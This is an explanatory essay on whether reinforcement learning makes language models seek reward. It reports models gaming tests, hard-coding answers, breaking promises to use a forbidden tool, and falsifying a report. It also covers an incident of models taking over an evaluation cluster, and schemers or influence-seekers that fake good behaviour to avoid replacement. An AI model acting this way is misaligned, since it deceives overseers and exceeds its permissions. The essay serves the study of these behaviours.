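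The example shows that Turner's restriction to model-free training does not guarantee a policy that ignores reward. A policy that takes reward into account can develop only if its input contains rewards or clues to them, and if the tasks vary enough for those clues to be useful. But the example does not test whether the policy is a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, because pulling the rewarded lever is the whole task.

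### Language models already know about reward

In 2022 Turner argued that reward-seeking would probably have to take hold early in training to become an agent's main goal, and that an agent early in training would know nothing about reward. The argument fits people, who value friends and hobbies long before they learn anything about the brain's reward system. But language models are trained on text about reward, graders and reinforcement learning before their own reinforcement learning begins, and Turner withdrew the argument for this reason in December 2025. He had said in the original essay that he had not analysed what pretraining would change.

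In the earlier example of the coin and the wall, one update added 0.25 to the weight of a reward forecast with an input value of 1, and so added 0.25 to the score of the chosen action. If the input value were only 0.1, the weight would rise by 0.025 and the score by 0.0025, a hundredth as much. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* illustrates the same concern with what it calls "rich-get-richer dynamics", in which the state of a model before reinforcement learning shapes what the training reinforces.

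Turner now worries that pretraining also teaches models the stereotype of a clever AI that always seeks reward, and that they later act it out because they take themselves to be clever AIs. He also thinks developers could easily train a reward optimizer on purpose. They could tell a model to maximize reward, collect its answers, and train the model on those answers without the instruction, as Azarbal and colleagues did with GPT-4o-mini.

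Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't spontaneously produce a reward optimizer. A model can know what reward is without using that knowledge to decide what to do. Something in training would have to make thinking about reward more useful than the alternatives.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, presents the hypothesis that reinforcement learning on outcomes is the main cause of reward-seeking. Attending to the grader reliably gets high reward under almost any reward function, while other habits tend to work only on certain tasks.

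Suppose the agent in the coin example has three tasks, each a choice between two actions. Each task has its own feature, such as the coin, which marks the right action in that task alone. A shared feature, "what the grader wants", marks the right action in all three. All the features have an input value of 1, and all weights start at 0. The agent makes one rewarded choice in each task, with the same step size of 0.5.

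| Update | Probability of the right action beforehand | Rise in both weights | Task's own weight afterwards | Shared weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Task 2 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| Task 3 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.66 |

If the coin and the grader's wishes now point in opposite directions in task 1, the agent follows the grader with probability 0.60. In a new task where only the shared feature applies, it picks what the grader wants with probability 0.66. If it had instead practised three times on task 1, both weights would have reached 0.59, and it would be equally likely to follow the coin or the grader when they conflict in that task.

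This illustration assumes a shared feature that is already active and correct in every task, which a real model might lack. The same arithmetic applies to any feature that is useful in every task. A feature for "what the user wants" would gain just as much as long as the grader and the user agreed.

### A race between two ways of earning reward

*Physics of RL* models the idea as a process over time. It sorts a language model's attempts at a task into those that reason about reward and act on it, and those that use habits or skills specific to the task. Each kind has its own skill level, which is the average reward it earns. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, describes the framework as one in which a well-rewarded behaviour becomes more skilful and strengthens the motive behind it at the expense of other motives.

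Let p be the probability of a reward-seeking attempt and g its advantage in average reward over a direct one. If a single adjustable number, the log-odds of p, controls the choice, then REINFORCE changes that number on average by

α × p(1 − p) × g.

The factor p(1 − p) makes the update tiny when reward-seeking is rare. Meanwhile, the policy gets nearly all its practice at doing the task directly, so the advantage g may vanish before reward-seeking becomes common.

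In a simplified calculation, each step reduces 1/p by about αg while p is small. Suppose α is 0.5, g starts at 0.2, and direct practice shrinks g by 1% per step. Then 1/p falls by 0.1 in the first step and by about 0.1/0.01 = 10 over the whole of training. A model that began by reasoning about reward in one attempt in 100 ends up doing so only slightly more often, in about one attempt in 90.

Now suppose the model trains on 91 environments in parallel, and an increase in reward-seeking in one carries over to each of the others at a tenth of its strength, while direct skills don't carry over. Reward-seeking in each environment then gets 1 + 90 × 0.1 = 10 times the push, enough to bring 1/p down by about 100, and it spreads before its advantage is gone. If the model had started with one reward-seeking attempt in 1,000, reward-seeking would need about 991 environments to spread this way. The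 fuller model in *Physics of RL* shows a similar pattern: the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it needs to win, and the relationship is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot.

With a single environment, reward-seeking can win either by starting with an advantage that direct practice is too slow to remove, or by starting level and improving faster. The essay also simulates environments that differ in difficulty and in how similar they are to one another, where learning carries over more between similar ones. Variety still favours reward-seeking in these simulations, provided reward-seeking earns more on average and carries over at least as well as the direct skills.

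The essay describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic. It assumes that every attempt is either reward-seeking or not, that both approaches can eventually reach perfect performance, and that the effects of different environments add up. It also assumes that getting better at the task directly does not improve the reward-seeking attempts, though in practice a reward-seeking model still has to do the mathematics to get a high score in mathematics. Relaxing this last assumption would make it easier for training to produce reward-seeking.

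Commenters raised objections that are harder to fix. One wanted the model to account for the effort of thinking about the grader, since that effort might be better used on the task. Another found it useful to treat speed of learning as a separate quantity, but thought that narrower motives might draw attention to the most effective strategies and so be easier to learn. Arithmetic was another example of something that generalizes well but isn't reward-seeking.

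*Physics of RL* suggests testing its theory on small language models for which researchers have deliberately made reasoning about reward advantageous. The researchers would first train on each environment alone, to measure how quickly this reasoning spreads and how much it carries over to other environments, and then train on several together. If the theory is right, reward-seeking should need less of a head start when there are more environments.

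### Measuring how traits spread

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It is meant to measure the separate training pressures that make a trait of a model more or less common, so that developers can act on the cause of a bad trait. Van der Weij and colleagues tested the framework on several reinforcement learning set-ups. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking.

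Holding compute fixed matters because adding environments would otherwise also add training. The three-task example is the fairer comparison because it keeps the number of updates at three. Training on one task raised that task's own weight to 0.59, but when the updates were spread over three tasks, no task's own weight rose above 0.25.

A closely related calculation comes from evolutionary biology. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the average level T of any trait changes in one training step by

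ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs].

Here s is the amount of the trait in an answer, and ω is the answer's probability after the update divided by its probability before. The covariance measures whether answers with more of the trait became more likely. The other term measures changes in s for the same answer, which can happen if s measures activity inside the network. This term is zero for a trait visible in the text. This is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait.

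For example, suppose 20% of a model's answers mention the grader. If an update multiplies the probability of those answers by 1.2 and the probability of the others by 0.95, the covariance is 0.2 × 1.2 − 0.2 = 0.04, and the share rises to 24%. The result is the same whether mentioning the grader helped to earn the reward or merely tended to accompany good answers. Soubki and colleagues call the spread of a trait that the reward does not target "hitchhiking".

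They tested the equation on a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which had to answer arithmetic questions with four options each. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The suggestions were right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the training run. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. Even suggestions that were right half the time were better than random guesses, which are right a quarter of the time.

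The equation's estimates closely matched the measured change. This is limited evidence that the equation can predict the effects of training, because it holds by definition and calculating ω requires the updated model. Forecasting whether reward-seeking will spread also requires predicting which answers an update will favour. The experiment does show a model learning to rely on an outside clue to the right answer, which is rather like relying on a guess about the grader. Direct evidence on reward-seeking is mixed. Reasoning about the grader increased during the training of OpenAI's o3, but *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) could not reproduce the Apollo and OpenAI results in the open model Olmo 3.

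### Other motives that score equally well

If training selects for behaviour, it can't distinguish between motives that produce the same behaviour. The behavioral selection model, a theory about cognitive patterns, starts from this point. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) explains these patterns as computations within an AI that influence its actions. According to the model, a pattern gains influence to the extent that it causes behaviour that leads training to keep it. When several patterns do equally well, the outcome depends on what the AI was like before training and on what networks learn easily.

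Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* applies the model to three kinds of motive that could all earn close to the maximum reward. Fitness-seekers want reward or something closely tied to being selected. Schemers want something else in the long run and score well to keep their influence. A kludge combines narrower motives that together cover the training tasks, perhaps a liking for tidy code, a wish to please users and a habit of special-casing faulty tests.

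Fitness-seekers and schemers each have one goal that applies everywhere, so varied training might favour either over a kludge. But a schemer also has to check that scoring well still serves its long-term goal. If the answer is always yes during training, the check never changes the schemer's behaviour, and training may erode it, leaving a fitness-seeker. This is plausible, but it assumes the check is a separate part of the network that training can erode, and nobody has shown that real models are built like that.

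A model that wants to do what its developers intend also has one general goal. It earns less reward than a reward-seeker only where the grader makes mistakes. Redwood Research notes that developers can narrow that gap with techniques such as inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt permits the behaviour that a faulty grader rewards. How strongly training favours reward-seeking over good intentions therefore depends a lot on how often the grader is wrong.

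Wanting reward is only one way to be a fitness-seeker. A policy might care about the total reward of an episode (a stretch of actions that are scored together) or only about the return that reinforces its current action. The two lead to the same behaviour when a single reward arrives at the end without discounting, as is usual for language models, but they can differ when rewards arrive along the way. For example, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9, an action that gains 1 now and loses 1.05 at the next step has a return of 1 − 0.945 = 0.055. A policy that cares about the return takes this action, although it lowers the undiscounted total by 0.05.

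An influence-seeker wants to keep shaping the deployed model's behaviour and will give up reward to do so, which makes it harder to detect. Developers could offer a model real control over its own training inside a sealed-off computer and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A policy that cared only about current reward would have a reason to do this if it believed the offer, but an influence-seeker would leave its reward alone because it would expect to be replaced afterwards. Redwood Research warns that developers who keep training until models pass such tests may be selecting for influence-seekers or schemers.

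## Do language models trained by reinforcement learning seek reward?

Coding models often cheat on the tests meant to check their work, and people sometimes take this as proof that the models want reward. Meinke, who supervised the Apollo and OpenAI experiments on reward-seeking, wrote in December 2026 that many people still confuse it with reward hacking. Neither implies the other. Together with ordinary honest work, the earlier examples make up four cases:

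| | Intended behaviour | Unintended behaviour with high reward |
|---|---|---|
| **No thought of the grader** | Ordinary honest work | The boat-racing program |
| **Acts on what it expects the grader to reward** | Avoiding a hack for fear of being caught | Hard-coding answers for a higher score |

By counting hacks, a developer can tell which models hack but not which ones seek reward. Meinke thinks the motive matters more, because a competent reward-seeker behaves well under good oversight and may stop once it expects the grader to be absent or easy to fool. Meinke cites an incident in which models hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and took over an internal evaluation cluster. Training had surely never rewarded those particular actions, so Meinke attributes them to a general pursuit of high scores. This explanation relies on an inference about the models' motive,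 which is hard to establish.

### What models write about their graders

Models that reason in writing sometimes mention graders. In one test, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even ones. A late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3, saved before any safety training, reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. Another model added irrelevant text-processing code to its program because a hidden grading script checked for it.

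Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, who also worked on the later experiments, studied a broader behavior they call metagaming, in which a model reasons about oversight or feedback outside the scenario it has been given. A metagaming model need not be reward-seeking, since it may think about its overseers and then ignore them. In March 2026 they reported that metagaming increased during the capabilities-only part of o3's training. The released o3, which had also been through safety training, scored lower than the late checkpoint in *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*. The discussion there left open how much of the tendency safety training had removed and how much it had only hidden, though it described the tendency as "definitely not completely undone".

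Turner pointed out in December 2025 that a model may write "to get higher reward, I should do X" for several reasons. It may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating a pattern from its pretraining text, where AIs often talk about reward. It may also want reward as a means to something else. The sentence counts against his 2022 prediction only if the model wants reward for its own sake.

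A model's written reasoning can also omit the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* reports that, on tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints wrote about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39–42%. The paper also describes findings from Anthropic's system cards, the reports that accompany its models. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor reading the network's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it.

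The system card for Claude Fable 5 reports that simple classifiers applied to the model's internal activity could distinguish training environments that were easy to hack from those that were not, and that the distinction grew clearer over training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. The representation therefore affects what the model does, which written remarks alone cannot show. But a model that was only trying to do its task well might also use information about how its work will be checked, so this is evidence of awareness more than of motive.

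### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A capable model may recognise a test that simply tells it what the grader likes and checks whether it complies. In one transcript, a model chose what users wanted because it reasoned that graders would reward that choice, so reward-seeking reasoning produced an answer that looked loyal to users. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes how to avoid this problem by changing the model's beliefs before the test begins.

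They used synthetic document fine-tuning, which is further training on invented articles, memos and textbooks written as though a false claim were true. In one invented transcript of a company meeting, OpenAI's leadership insists on double quotation marks in code. The documents describe only what people or graders prefer, but never how an AI responded, so the model has no behaviour to imitate.

Teaching a model one false belief, such as that the grader likes a certain coding style, would not be enough to show that it seeks reward, because the model might adopt the style after concluding that users like it too. In early trials, researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership. When it read that European law required a certain style, it decided that the leadership must support the law and adopted the style for that reason.

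So the researchers set the grader against another authority. They trained two copies of the same model. One copy learned that the grader G prefers a feature f, such as a compact way of building lists, while the opposing authority D prefers the alternative, ¬f. The other copy learned the reverse. If R is the proportion of answers with feature f, then

grader gap = R(G prefers f, D prefers ¬f) − R(G prefers ¬f, D prefers f).

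Suppose the first copy uses the compact style in 70% of its answers and the second in 40%. The gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both authorities would have a gap of zero, and one that favoured the opposing authority would have a negative gap. Both copies read about both styles, so a general drift towards one style cancels out in the subtraction.

The opposing authorities were the users of coding assistants, OpenAI's leadership, and a fictional European law called the Digital Code Clarity Act. The law served as a control because the researchers expected it to have the least influence on models in a coding task. They tested three style choices that make little difference to a program's quality: how to build lists, which quotation marks to use, and whether to handle errors or let the program stop. Each side of a conflict had about 4,600 documents, or 10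 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

Most of the paper's results are in log-odds, ln(R/(1 − R)), because percentage points understate changes near 0 or 100%. A rise from 98% to 99% is only one point, but it roughly doubles the odds.

### What happened to o3

The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints from o3's capabilities training. For each checkpoint they trained 36 models, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairs of authorities and both directions of belief, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew as training went on, whichever authority the grader was paired with. The gaps between users, leadership and the law changed comparatively little.

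The researchers checked several explanations for the rise and found none that adequately accounted for it. For example, a later checkpoint might be better at absorbing the documents, or might reason for longer and so be more likely to recall them, but either change should also have widened the gaps between the other authorities. The rise was clear on short Python problems, but results were mixed on a set of longer programming exercises.

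Quotation marks are harmless, so Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. In this test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain file-editing tool, but it can't finish its coding task without the tool. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost and that OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other had learned the reverse. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise:

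| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In one transcript, the late checkpoint's reasoning included both that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure and that its answers are usually graded on whether the tests pass. It then made the promise and used the tool anyway. The researchers picked this transcript as a striking example, but the percentages come from about 300 attempts for each condition. A second test, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies a regulatory report, showed the same pattern.

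The late checkpoint was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read the documents, so these figures don't show that the documents taught it to lie. Learning that the grader rewards honesty made it keep its promise almost every time. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its starting level, probably because they drew attention to honesty in general. The late model could therefore be honest, but whether it was depended heavily on what it expected to score well.

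### Does the method measure what it claims to?

To check the method on models with known loyalties, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, to please the grader, the users and the leadership respectively. On short Python problems, the method identified the right authority each time. On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to that version's training, since it had learned its role least well and started from a model that already favoured the grader.

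A better test used two models that Redwood Research had trained separately by reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Both had learned to get high scores by editing the test files. Documents about list-building affected these models more than the original models, which suggests that the training had taught them more than a narrow trick. The average gap in the grader's favour on that style choice rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model. Redwood had independently got the impression that gpt-oss-120b had absorbed the training more deeply.

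This is fairly strong evidence that learning to hack tests can make a model more responsive to graders in general, since the documents never mentioned test files. It also suggests that the two concepts Meinke separates often occur together in practice.

The method limits what can be concluded from the o3 result. The evidence of an increase during training comes from a single run of one family of models, and mostly from short tasks. Fine-tuning may also have changed the models in other ways, which the researchers did not rule out by broadly comparing the originals with the fine-tuned versions. The measurement depends on which authorities the researchers chose, so another influence, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models, might outweigh the grader. A model that tends to seek reward on coding tasks may not do so in ordinary conversation.

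The researchers had to adjust their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably. If it finds no sign of reward seeking in a new model, they write, this could mean that the model doesn't seek reward or that the documents didn't work.

### A failed replication on Olmo 3

That problem arose in December 2026, when vigji tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3 during ARENA, a training course for AI safety researchers, and the effect did not appear. Olmo 3 suits the experiment because its developers published checkpoints from before and after its reinforcement learning.

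The two experiments differ in several ways. Olmo 3 comes in versions with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, according to *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance*. OpenAI hasn't published o3's size, but o3 was one of its leading models and was probably trained with reinforcement learning on a much larger scale. Before reinforcement learning, Olmo 3 was also trained on example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then on pairs of better and worse answers. The o3 checkpoints had no safety training. The belief-changing step may also have differed, since Højmark and colleagues updated all of o3's weights, whereas vigji published adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a frozen model. Using adapters can't alone explain the null result, since the method worked with them on gpt-oss-120b.

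Reinforcement learning affected Olmo's awareness of being tested. Its remarks about being evaluated roughly doubled between the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model and a successor trained the same way for about three more weeks. This makes it less likely that Olmo was simply too weak to represent its situation, though a model can notice a test without trying to please its grader.

The training tasks may matter more than size. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model trained on tasks it could hack became one of the most misaligned models in the study, behaving badly in tests unrelated to the hack. If Olmo 3's training offered fewer chances to exploit the grader's mistakes, attending to the grader would have brought it little extra reward. This explanation fits both the o3 result and the null result, but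 testing it would require varying the tasks while holding the model fixed.

### Training a reward-seeker on purpose

Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic came close to such a test in 2026. They took an early snapshot from the reinforcement learning of Claude Opus 4.8 and trained it on a large, varied set of real reward hacks. They think the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, is described reasonably well as a "reward-on-the-episode seeker", meaning that it seems to pursue a high score on the current task for its own sake.

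The snapshot had never carried out an unauthorized cyberattack before this training. Qi and colleagues therefore consider reward hacking a plausible cause of the misalignment behind recent incidents in which models carried out such attacks. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Deliberately Trained an Extremely Misaligned, Reward-Seeking AI*, presented the work as a test of how bad a model could get without human intervention. Because the experiment was a deliberate worst case, it shows what a lot of successful hacking can do to a strong model, but it gives much less evidence about how far ordinary training goes in that direction. Still, Qi and colleagues warn that hacking is very hard to eliminate from large training runs and will probably become harder to eliminate as models improve. They recommend searching training environments for flaws, monitoring transcripts, and using inoculation prompting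 to limit the harm from hacks that these checks miss.

### Turner's reply and his predictions

Well before these results, readers had been asking Turner whether so much reward hacking meant that his 2022 essay was wrong. He partly agreed and drafted a post admitting that some of his predictions had failed, but then decided that the essay was about something else. In his reply of December 2025, he blames the confusion on the term "reward hacking", which a 2016 paper on AI safety had used for both specification gaming and reward optimization. In specification gaming, an AI finds an unintended way to produce outputs that score well. In reward optimization, it tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for example by rewriting the function that computes it. Turner argues that nearly all the hacking observed so far is specification gaming.

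For evidence on the other kind, Turner cites *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 study in which Anthropic researchers gradually led Claude towards modifying its own reward function. He reports 8 modifications in 33,000 trials and concludes that the model did not care to tamper. Anthropic was more worried, and presented the study as an investigation of how specification gaming could in principle develop into more serious behaviour. The very low rate is compatible with both readings. But developers have greatly expanded reinforcement learning since 2024, so the study is weak evidence about the models of 2026.

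Turner then stated what would prove him wrong. Someone would have to publish a credible result showing a system trained by reinforcement learning that meets three conditions:

- Given a clear choice, it prefers more reward without completing the task to completing the task without more reward, more than 70% of the time and across diverse tasks.
- The behaviour comes from standard training, without instructions to maximize reward or fine-tuning on demonstrations of doing so.
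- The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by altering stored values or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

The o3 experiment probably meets the condition about standard training. The documents gave the model beliefs about the grader, but its sensitivity to those beliefs grew during ordinary reinforcement learning.

It comes surprisingly close to meeting the condition about choices. When the late checkpoint believed that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished, it kept its promise in 91% of attempts, leaving the task undone. But a model can keep a promise for other reasons, and the early checkpoint, with the same beliefs, kept its promise in 76% of attempts. The two tests also both measure honesty, so they do not cover a diverse set of tasks.

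Of Turner's conditions, the o3 experiment clearly fails only the one about influencing the reward signal. Its models tried to satisfy the grader and had no opportunity in these tests to rewrite the reward. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came a little closer to meeting that condition in an evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests, which helps a model game a task but doesn't change how the task is scored. The takeover of an evaluation cluster that Meinke mentions could be closer still, depending on what the models did there. But one incident would not establish a reliable preference, so none of these results proves Turner wrong by his own criteria.

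Those criteria are stricter than his definition of a reward optimizer, which requires only that an agent reliably choose reward over the task. A model that abandoned every task to please its grader would still not meet them if it never interfered with the reward signal. In the same reply, Turner noted that there was no experimental data on reward optimization without tampering. Højmark and colleagues have since produced some, and it is evidence against the broader expectation that trained models would have only a secondary interest in reward. A commenter on Turner's reply doubted that o3 would seize its reward signal if it could, but expected further training to produce models that at least partly seek reward.

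Turner's second prediction, about the cause of the behaviour, is harder to refute. A result would have to meet all three conditions and also show that the behaviour does not come from a stereotype of reward-seeking AIs that the model learned from stories in its pretraining text. Researchers could show this by repeating the result in a model that had never read about AI, by reliably removing the stereotype, or by tracing the behaviour to reinforcement learning alone. The comparison of o3's checkpoints can't distinguish these causes, because reinforcement learning may have been strengthening a stereotype that the model already had.
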